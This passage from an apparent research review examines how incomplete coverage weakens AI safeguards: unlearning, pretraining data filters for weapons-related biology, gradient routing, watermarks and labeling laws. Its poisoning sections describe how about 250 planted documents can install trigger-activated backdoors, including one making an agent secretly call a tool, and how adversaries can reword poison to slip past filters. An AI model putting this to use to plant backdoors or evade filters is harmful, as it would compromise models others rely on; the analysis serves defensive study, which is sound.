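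Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter content while the model is in use. Such a filter has to recognize the forbidden material. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman probably has to learn from such pictures, so a company that removes the character from its model would still keep information about him elsewhere in the system.

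### Widening the forget set

The company can look for duplicates before unlearning and add them to the forget set. Hashes and MinHash would miss most paraphrases, so the company would also have to compare meanings or individual facts, and those comparisons are more likely to produce mistakes.

Even a very low false-positive rate can lead to many wrongful deletions in a large corpus. Suppose 20 copies of an article are scattered among 10 million documents. A search finds 19 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other documents, or about 100. The company would delete 119 documents, about five in six of which are unrelated to the article. A person could check 119 documents by hand, but not the results of thousands of such requests.

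Some deletions are wrong even when the search works as intended. Two news agencies may report the same event, but only one may ask the company to remove its articles. US copyright law protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so a copyright request gives the company little reason to delete the other agency's report. However, a paraphrase that names the patient and her diagnosis harms her as much as the original does. The company therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of request.

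For a broad concept, there may be no good threshold for what to remove. Bogen and colleagues note that removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would leave photos of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue might work, but it would also remove a lot of material that nobody objected to.

In Jiang and colleagues' news data, 32% of the facts in the forgotten articles also appear in articles that are supposed to be kept. Removing every fact in the forgotten articles would mean removing these shared facts too. Jiang and colleagues instead stopped counting them as facts the model should forget. This makes the test fairer to the methods, but anyone who wanted those facts removed could still get them from the model.

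A wider forget set also makes unlearning harder. When Singh and colleagues doubled the number of famous people a model had to forget from 10 to 20, without changing the settings, the share of questions it could still answer rose from 6% to 17%. The model can also lose related knowledge. In their test on historical topics, accuracy on questions the model was supposed to still answer fell from 60% to 56% with JensUn and to 45% with NPO, another common method.

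Retraining avoids most of this damage, at least for a model small enough to retrain. When Ye and colleagues retrained a small network, deleting all the duplicates instead of half lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images by only about one percentage point.

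## How much can a filter miss before its protection fails?

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data avoids having to make the model forget it later, but every filter misses some documents. How much damage those documents do depends on what the developer wants to prevent. When the filter is meant to keep a model ignorant of a subject, each missed document adds a little knowledge. But if someone planted the documents to sabotage the model, missing about 250 of them can be enough for the attack to succeed, even among hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text.

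### A blocklist and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had to check about 410 million web documents for biology relevant to weapons. Running a neural network on all of them would have taken a lot of computation, so they began with a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on such biology, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were reasonably specific to it. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, almost 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. In the full pipeline, a small classifier selects which of the rest to delete. This filtering adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

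The classifier checks only the documents that the blocklist flags, so it can clear harmless ones but can't catch dangerous ones that the blocklist missed. The pipeline's recall therefore can't exceed the blocklist's 98%. Most of the target documents used to measure that recall were papers like those that supplied the blocklist's terms, or versions that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. Recall could be lower on ordinary web pages, because a forum post that describes the same methods in everyday words might contain none of the terms.

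For their two main filtered models, the researchers used only the blocklist on the first 500 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included more scientific text. For one model, they again used only the blocklist, which deleted 9.4% of the documents in this final stage. For the other, they added the classifier, which reduced deletions to 5.0%.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They dropped the 32% of questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the four options alone, without seeing the question. In a second test, the model never sees the options side by side. Instead, the researchers compute the probability it assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and random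 guessing would give 25% on both biology tests.

| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
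| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they still scored 9 to 12 points above chance, either because they had kept some knowledge or because they were good at ruling out implausible options. Their general knowledge barely changed.

The four filters gave similar results, but all of them were fairly strict, so the comparison doesn't show how fast protection declines as a filter misses more. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model whose training data was filtered with a much more lenient classifier, which deleted only 0.94% of the documents in the first phase. They left this model out of the comparison, although its scores would have helped to show that decline.

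### Fine-tuning and prompts

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subjects. Safeguards that developers add after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but did not improve the filtered models' answers on biology.

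Filtered models can still use biology missing from their training data if it appears in the prompt, and circuit breaking did help in this case. On 1,000 questions that anyone could answer from the abstract of a certain paper, models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstract when given it. No combination of defenses held up when the adversary both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

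Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without learning any particular fact.

### What labeling errors do

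The effect of filtering errors is clearer in smaller models, which researchers can train many times. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page about farming could lose a sentence on food poisoning and keep the rest.

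The effect of filtering was measured by how little training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, filtering individual tokens was equivalent to dividing the training computation by more than 7,000. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to dividing it by about 30.

They then added errors by flipping labels at random, from medical to harmless or the reverse. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

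e = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The best classifier had an accuracy of a = 0.89, so its error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. In models with up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase in the error rate from its starting point made the filter much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

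These random flips both leave medical tokens in the data and delete harmless ones, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of misses. They also spread the misses evenly over all medical topics. Real misses tend to cluster, so a filter could get a good average result on medical text even if the model had learned a lot about one disease.

### Trading harmless text for recall

A developer with an unreliable classifier can catch more dangerous documents by lowering the score at which the classifier deletes text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 dangerous documents and 99,000 harmless ones. At its usual threshold, the classifier leaves 200 dangerous documents and 97,000 harmless ones. At a much lower threshold, it leaves only 10 dangerous documents but still keeps 59,000 harmless ones. A large model may be able to learn most of what it needs from the remaining text.

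Rathi and Radford found this pattern when they lowered the threshold. With enough scale, stricter filtering separated medical knowledge from other knowledge better, but the models became worse at predicting non-medical text. They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough computing power.

However, they did this experiment with their best classifier. A weak one would have to delete more harmless text to reach the same recall, and if it gave some dangerous documents the same scores as ordinary ones, no practical threshold would catch them. Another of their tests supports the claim better. They trained classifiers on coarse labels, which marked a whole sentence or document as medical, and the filters were only slightly worse than those based on token labels.

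### How fast a filtered model catches up

Even after good filtering, a model may quickly learn the missing subject if someone fine-tunes it on that subject. *DETER* measures how long filtering delays this learning for medicine and tries to lengthen the delay. A classifier ranks web documents by medical content, and the filter deletes the highest-ranked ones until a fifth of all tokens are gone. The model trains normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents, which makes it worse at predicting them.

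The adversary then fine-tunes the model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicts such papers as well as a model trained without a filter. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. RMU is an unlearning method that the researchers applied to the filtered model after training.

| Parameters | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Token filter | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
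| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, were enough to cancel the effect of document filtering on this measure. Suppression raised the amount about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only 0.01% of the model's training data.

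These amounts are weak evidence of how many documents a filter can miss before its protection fails. The filter probably let through far more than 100,000 medical tokens during training, and the model was still worse at medicine than the unfiltered one. The same text seems to have a much larger effect when a model trains on it all at once at the end than when it is scattered among billions of other tokens.

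The experiments also don't show how well suppression works when the classifier makes errors, because the researchers didn't systematically vary the classifier's quality. Suppression can counteract what the model learns from a missed document only if its effect spreads beyond the documents used for suppression. There is some evidence that it does, since the models became worse at PubMed papers and medical exam questions, neither of which the researchers had used for suppression. In the smallest model, suppression made relearning harder even without a filter, although it worked considerably better with one.

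False positives may do more harm here than in ordinary filtering. If the classifier mistakes a harmless document for a medical one, the model can lose that document and also be trained against its content. The same classifier chose some of the test documents, so the test may not reveal all of its errors. The PubMed papers and exam questions are a partial check for such errors.

### Drawing missed text into removable weights

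Some methods are designed for incomplete labels. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) sets aside part of a network for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled dangerous updates only this part. After training, the developer deletes the part and the knowledge stored there.

Unlabeled dangerous text can change any weight, but it tends to change the part of the network reserved for labeled dangerous text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Their explanation is that the labeled text makes the reserved part good at predicting the subject. That part is also active when the model processes unlabeled text on the subject, so it already predicts much of that text correctly. This leaves less error for training to reduce, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same things.

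A comparison with another method, DEMix, supports this explanation. DEMix also has a separate part for dangerous text, but it keeps that part switched off for all unlabeled text, so the part can't help there. DEMix failed unless every target document had a label.

Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with filtering on a small model trained on children's stories. The target was stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, gradient routing remained effective even when only half of the target text had labels. Filtering resisted retraining best when the labels were complete. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

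In a larger model with 700 million parameters, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to a reserved part of the model. They deleted that part, repaired the model with some general training, and then retrained it briefly on two virology documents. Its loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on virology text and 0.032 on general text. Excluding the 20 tokens lowered the virology increase only to 0.171, so the deletion had removed more than those words. The deletion was crude, though, because before the repair it had raised the loss on general text even more than on virology text.

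*Beyond Data Filtering* develops the idea further. Text labeled dangerous changes only the reserved weights. The method switches those weights off while training on some of the text known to be safe, so the model learns to work without them. The model trains normally on everything else, including dangerous text the classifier missed.

The main test used a model with 64 million parameters and stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The researchers withheld the label from part of the Spanish text and measured leakage:

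leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens)

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the new method left the model with as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.0067. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% unlabeled, and was lower in larger models.

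If m is the unlabeled share and λ the leakage, a plain filter would need a recall of 1 − λm to do equally well. For m = 0.2 and λ = 0.0067, that is 99.87%. Even with 40% unlabeled and the highest leakage in the range, it is 99.2%.

The method reduces the model's general ability somewhat. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabeled, the model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was after 80% of its training. In a second experiment, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and the loss in general ability was equivalent to about 5% of the training computation.

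The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one. After ordinary filtering of the biology articles it needed 85 million, and after RMU it needed 13 million. The filtering figure is hundreds of times higher than in *DETER*, probably because the tests differ. On Wikipedia, the unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of the kind of biology article the filtered one was missing. In *DETER*, the unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up on PubMed partly by learning how medical papers are written.

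All this evidence comes from small models, and the leakage figures come from labels withheld at random. The unlabeled Spanish was therefore similar to the labeled Spanish, which makes absorption easier. If a classifier missed a whole branch of virology, the reserved weights might be less useful for predicting it, and more of that knowledge could end up in the rest of the model. The experiment with 20 virology tokens suggests that absorption can reach related text, but doesn't show how distantly related that text can be.

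Localization also creates an untreated copy, which filtering would not. The model has all the dangerous knowledge until the developer deletes the reserved weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* presents this as an advantage, because a developer could keep the complete version for trusted users such as medical researchers. The developer would then have to keep that version from leaking.

### Documents planted on purpose

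A developer may also want to filter out documents that an adversary has written to change the model. Often the adversary wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the adversary must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger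 and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were still enough, though they made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. An adversary can therefore plant a backdoor by poisoning a tiny fraction of a dataset, whereas people who alter their own pictures to make them useless for training need to treat almost all of them.

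Souly and colleagues got similar results for a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. They also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data there from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

### The recall needed against a fixed number

If N planted documents reach the filter and k are enough for the backdoor, the filter has to leave fewer than k. Its recall must therefore satisfy

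recall > 1 − k/N

For k = 250 and N = 10,000, recall must be above 97.5%. The next table shows how the required recall rises with the number of planted documents, and how many of them a filter with 98% recall would miss.

| Planted documents | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Left by a filter with 98% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 75% | 20 |
| 10,000 | Above 97.5% | 200 |
| 100,000 | Above 99.75% | 2,000 |
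| 1,000,000 | Above 99.975% | 20,000 |

Leaving 200 poisoned documents isn't necessarily safe, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 in these experiments. A filter would need 99% recall to leave only 100 out of 10,000. Some training methods have a proven limit on how many poisoned items they tolerate, and a developer who used one could substitute that number for k.

A percentage is a poor guarantee because the adversary chooses how many poisoned documents to plant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus, so normal collection and cleaning of web text already exclude 99.87% of such comments. To get 250 into the corpus, an adversary would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.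 If the developer added a filter that caught 97.5% of the remaining comments, the adversary would need about 7.7 million pages. That could be a serious obstacle, but because of the difficulty of posting on so many pages rather than the percentage itself.

A filter's recall in tests may also overstate its recall against an adversary. Planted documents are often alike, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter should easily detect random gibberish, but an adversary who knows the filter can try different wordings until one gets through, then use that wording in every document.

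### How far the 250 figure applies

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one simple behavior in models with at most 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior takes more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the experiment with German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

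Later experiments also suggest that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a tool. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Even runs in which nearly half of the examples were poisoned failed if there were too few poisoned examples. But the amount of harmless data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

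The difference between 250 and 1,000 could come from the behavior, the stage of training or the stricter definition of success in *SilentCall*, which required the backdoor to work at least 90% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that 250 applies to every attack. With k = 1,000, a filter facing 10,000 planted examples would need only 90% recall.

Harmless data helps an adversary stay hidden. In *SilentCall*, the model learned from this data to behave normally when the trigger was absent. The backdoor was easier to detect if poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors from pretraining through three later training stages, at poisoning rates below 0.1%. It has only one run for each of these low-rate settings, which is too few to locate a threshold precisely.

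### Shares, counts and larger models

Protection against dangerous knowledge has no comparable threshold, but the first few errors weaken it most. In both the Spanish experiment and the test with flipped labels, filtering lost much of its effect after only a few errors. A model learns most from its first examples of a subject, so a drop in recall from 100% to 99% can matter more than a drop from 80% to 79%.

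Researchers disagree about how model size affects filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues from the poisoning results that larger models will need more accurate filters. If a fixed number of documents can change a model of any size, a filter that misses a constant share of a growing dataset will eventually miss too many. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering held larger models back more than smaller ones. They measured this only up to 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples a filter misses.

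The two findings may be compatible, because a backdoor is a single association that every planted document repeats, while medicine consists of many facts spread across many documents. A model trained on a missed article about asthma learns little about surgery from it. For a single fact, the number of surviving documents probably matters more than the overall share that survives. If ten documents describe a dangerous procedure and a filter has a 2% chance of missing each, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. A model may not retain a fact that appears only once in its training data, but a developer who is mainly worried about the procedure should search for those ten documents instead of relying on the filter's average recall.

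## What does a watermark show when other copies carry none?

If a detector finds a watermark, the item very probably came from a generator that adds it, however many other generators don't. Untreated copies therefore don't weaken a watermark in the way they weaken a cloak. But the more unmarked generators there are, the less anyone can conclude when the detector finds no mark.

### How a detector scores a text

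Dathathri and colleagues describe a simple version of SynthID-Text's knockout tournament in which eight candidate tokens compete in pairs over three rounds. Each round uses a different function g, which depends on the secret key and gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties broken at random. A random token scores 1 half the time. When two different tokens are paired, there is a 3/4 chance that at least one scores 1, so winning tokens have more 1s than chance would give.

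The detector averages these scores over the m rounds and the T tokens of the text:

Score(x) = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, rₜ is the random seed at that position, and gₗ is the function for round l. Ordinary text should score about 0.5 and watermarked text somewhat higher. The detector doesn't need access to the language model.

A long text is easier to recognize than a short one because the detector can average over more tokens. The mark is also weaker when the model has little choice of words. If the model almost always gives the same answer to a question, the paired candidates are usually identical and the tournament can't favor either. The detector can therefore miss a short factual answer that came from Gemini.

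### Marks that sit beside the content

Many image generators attach a record to the file instead of changing the picture. The best-known standard for these records is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential can name the AI system, camera or editing software used to make a picture, and a cryptographic signature reveals any later change to the record. But the signature doesn't keep the record attached to the picture (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*).

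*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that social media platforms often discard such metadata on upload to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. A picture can therefore lose its mark without anyone trying to hide its origin. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) describes a more durable version, which adds a watermark to the picture itself and stores a fingerprint of the picture, so that a platform can recover the lost metadata.

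### What an unmarked item shows

Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, and 60% of those 500 come from generators that mark their output. A detector finds 95% of the marks and has no false alarms, so it flags 285 pictures. Of the remaining 715, 215 are AI-made, so a picture it doesn't flag has about a 30% chance of being AI-made. If every generator marked its output, the detector would flag 475 pictures and miss 25, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

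In general, if p is the share of AI-made items, c the coverage and d the share of marks that the detector finds,

P(AI-made | no mark found) = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

The next table shows the same calculation at other levels of coverage, with the added assumption that the detector wrongly finds a mark in 1% of unmarked items.

| Coverage | Chance that an item is AI-made if the detector finds a mark | Chance if it finds none |
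|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 49% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |
| 40% | 97% | 38% |
| 60% | 98% | 30% |
| 80% | 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 99% | 5% |

Each extra point of coverage lowers the odds that an unmarked item is AI-made by about the same amount, so there is no sudden change like the one for unlearnable datasets. A found mark is strong evidence that an item is AI-made at most levels of coverage, but this depends on a low false-alarm rate, especially where AI-made items are rare. If only one picture in 20 were AI-made, a mark found at 60% coverage would mean a 75% chance that the picture was AI-made, instead of 98%.

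Coverage is also likely to be lower for the pictures that matter most, because someone who wants to deceive people can pick a generator that doesn't mark its output. If half the pictures in a set were deceptive fakes, and only 10% of those fakes came from generators that mark their output, an unmarked picture would still have a 48% chance of being a deceptive fake.

A detector that recognizes only one company's marks has a similar problem. TechInformed notes that California requires each provider to offer a detection tool, but the tool needs to recognize only that provider's own output. If the provider made a fifth of the AI pictures in the set, finding no mark would lower the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 45%. A user would have to try many providers' tools to learn much more.

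### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues generated at least two images with each of 50 widely used services and searched the image files, documentation and any available code for machine-readable marks. The table groups the services by where their models come from.

| Kind of service | Services tested | Mark found | Mark in some pictures only | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
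| Runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses another company's model through an online interface | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Open model hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Doesn't disclose the model it uses | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The paper's figure of 38% includes the five services that marked only some pictures, and falls to 28% without them. Only eight services used an invisible watermark, and most of the others relied on metadata. Nine put a visible label on the picture, but five of these let users avoid it, for example by paying for a subscription.

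These are shares of services, whereas the calculation above needs the share of pictures. ChatGPT and Gemini, which both marked their output, probably produce far more pictures than an obscure phone app, so coverage by picture could be well above 38%. But the number of services matters more to someone looking for an unmarked generator, and 31 of the 50 had no detectable mark. The researchers may have missed some private watermarks, but a mark that only its maker can detect doesn't help the public. Their count also predates the laws that now require marking, so coverage has probably risen.

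### What platforms do with the marks

Most people don't run a watermark detector, so they see only the labels that a platform displays. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* describes an audit of 516 posts in which five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated material. For a follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an Indicator reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

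IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* dates the follow-up to March 2026 and reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models. The content they failed to label therefore came from Google's or Meta's models, which suggests that platforms can recognize some companies' marks better than others. The audit covers only three large companies that use marks, so it provides no evidence about material from unmarked generators.

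Users see a label only when the generator marks a picture and the platform then labels it, so the two rates multiply. If generators mark 60% of AI pictures and a platform labels 14% of the marked ones, users see a label on about 8% of AI pictures. In a set where half the pictures are AI-made, an unlabeled one then has a 48% chance of being AI-made, so users learn almost nothing from a missing label.

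### Why open-weight generators limit coverage

SynthID-Text changes how a model's output is sampled, not the model's weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models that many people run independently. As with refusal training, a person who can download the weights doesn't need the service that applies the safeguard.

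The survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues shows how marks get lost in practice. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use a public watermarking program with some of their popular open models. But the researchers found no mark in pictures from any of the five most downloaded image models they tried through Hugging Face's built-in interface, though all five were versions of these companies' models. Many apps based on the same models also lacked the mark.

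Developers could instead build a watermark into the model, so that it marks pictures by default. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that this could raise coverage considerably, because most of the services that named their model used one from a handful of developers. It would not change the models without watermarks already on people's computers, which can keep producing unmarked pictures indefinitely.

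### Whom the laws bind

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Organizations that use these systems to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

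An amending law gave generators already on the market extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add marks (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Providers don't have to mark material made before 2 August (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). Years of unmarked pictures will therefore remain in circulation even if every provider complies.

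Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to demonstrate compliance. Signing it is voluntary, but the marking duty applies whether or not they sign.

Article 50 covers AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not the models behind them. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that an open-source license doesn't exempt a system, so a free image app has to mark its output. Developers who publish only weights have no such duty, and neither do end users, so someone who downloads a model and makes pictures at home seems to fall outside the rule. The law applies to foreign services offered in the EU, but enforcement could be difficult, since only 3 of the 40 apps and websites in the survey had a provider listed in an EU country.

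California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and the state amended it within weeks. The Act at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that since 30 September 2026 it has covered anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state. These producers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover text, so California doesn't require a scheme like SynthID-Text.

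From 1 January 2027, the California law also bars sites that offer generators for download from knowingly providing one that lacks the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). This could make unmarked open models harder to find, but "knowingly" could exempt hosts that don't check, and the rule doesn't affect copies people already have. If a developer learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must end the license or notify the licensee within 72 hours. It doesn't have to look for such cases, so anonymous downloaders are unlikely to be contacted. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announces a ban on deleting digital watermarks.

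China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to put hidden labels in the metadata of generated files and visible labels on content that could confuse the public. They also require platforms to check uploads for the hidden labels. Like Article 50, they mainly bind companies that offer a service, so they are hard to apply to a private person running a downloaded model.

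### Does partial marking mislead people?

Supporters of watermarking can accept that determined deceivers will avoid it, because most people who make a picture with ChatGPT or Gemini have no reason to look for an unmarked alternative. Platforms can use the marks to label these pictures. The marks also help developers keep machine-made pictures out of future training data, where they can degrade a model. Dathathri and colleagues present watermarking as one of several methods, to be combined with detectors that look for statistical signs of machine writing.

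Critics worry that labels on some fakes make the others more convincing. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California amendment's author argued that visible labels imply "that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect", whether or not either is true. His amendment removed the duty to offer users a visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for people to learn where content came from.

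Some experimental evidence supports the critics. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes research on the implied truth effect, in which people find unlabeled items more credible when other items carry a warning. The effect persisted when researchers explained the labeling policy to participants. However, those warnings concerned credibility, and an "AI-generated" label may affect people differently.

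The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that comes closer to AI labeling. They showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed them to either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both. People's response to a label therefore seems to depend partly on what else they think they are seeing, although this experiment measured trust in profiles, not belief in fakes.

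Many studies of AI labels can't test for false reassurance. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed the same article to a representative sample of British adults, with an AI label for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate, but the design can't show whether an unlabeled article gains credibility from appearing beside labeled ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that an earlier experiment on images used only misleading AI-generated pictures, so it couldn't show how labels affect harmless AI pictures or false claims illustrated with real photos.

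The absence of a mark justifies some extra trust in an item. In the example with 60% coverage, it lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to 30%. A viewer who wrongly assumed complete coverage would expect about 34 AI-made pictures among the 715 unmarked ones, when there are 215. A picture made without AI can also mislead, since a real photo can have a false caption.

A better experiment would show people feeds with 20%, 60% or 100% of the AI pictures labeled, and measure how often they believe the unlabeled fakes. The feeds should also include genuine photos, some with false captions. If belief in the unlabeled fakes rose as much at 20% coverage as at 60%, partial labeling would be doing harm at low coverage, and platforms would have reason to tell users how many AI pictures they fail to label.

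Labels can also mislead people about marked items. Disability Rights California told the committee that a person with ALS may use an AI voice to speak their own words, and that a label could make that speech look fake and reveal their disability. California has exempted systems designed mainly for such uses until 2029.

The state also plans to require manufacturers, starting in 2028, to have their cameras supply records for genuine pictures. People could then look for evidence that a photo is real instead of relying on the absence of an AI mark. But older cameras will still produce photos with no record, and viewers who expect one may wrongly distrust those photos.

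## When is it fair to assume full coverage?

A full-coverage test can support a claim about a method, such as that cloaked photos mislead a recognition model. Researchers and users often take it to also support a claim about a deployment, such as that a particular person who uses the cloaking program is hard to recognize. The arguments for and against the assumption affect these two claims differently.

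### The case for the assumption

Some protectors have every copy when they apply the treatment. A hospital can treat all its X-rays before releasing any, and a developer with the only copy of a model can apply unlearning to it before publishing the weights. In these cases, a full-coverage result can also support a claim about the deployment.

The case of the social media company in *Unlearnable Clusters*, which treats all its users' uploads, is less clear. Users still have the originals on their phones and may have posted them on other sites. Anyone with an account could also upload a photo and download the treated version, which gives them a matched pair without access to the company's program. The hospital has a similar problem if other hospitals have published untreated X-rays of the same kind. The protector therefore has to control its own files, and nobody else can have material that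 could replace them or be able to get both treated and untreated versions of the same item. A developer with unreleased weights comes closest to meeting these conditions, as long as it claims only to have changed its own model, since other companies' models may contain the same knowledge.

Another argument for assuming full coverage is that it lets a study test a different assumption on its own. *Unlearnable Clusters* treats every image so that it can test the assumption that the adversary sorts the images into the same classes as the protector. When the classes differed, earlier methods stopped working. If the training set had also contained clean images, it would have been hard to tell which change caused the failure.

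It makes sense to run the full-coverage test first because a method that fails at full coverage will usually fail at lower coverage too, since extra clean data rarely hurts an adversary. But passing the test doesn't show how fast protection declines as more copies are left untreated. For most image datasets, researchers can measure that decline by training a few more networks.

Supporters can also argue that a defense only has to raise the adversary's costs, which is what the Nightshade team says it wants to do. An adversary who expects to gain less from the data than it costs to use will leave it alone. However, the adversary can choose the cheaper of two options:

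cost = min(cost of overcoming the treatment, cost of finding an untreated copy)

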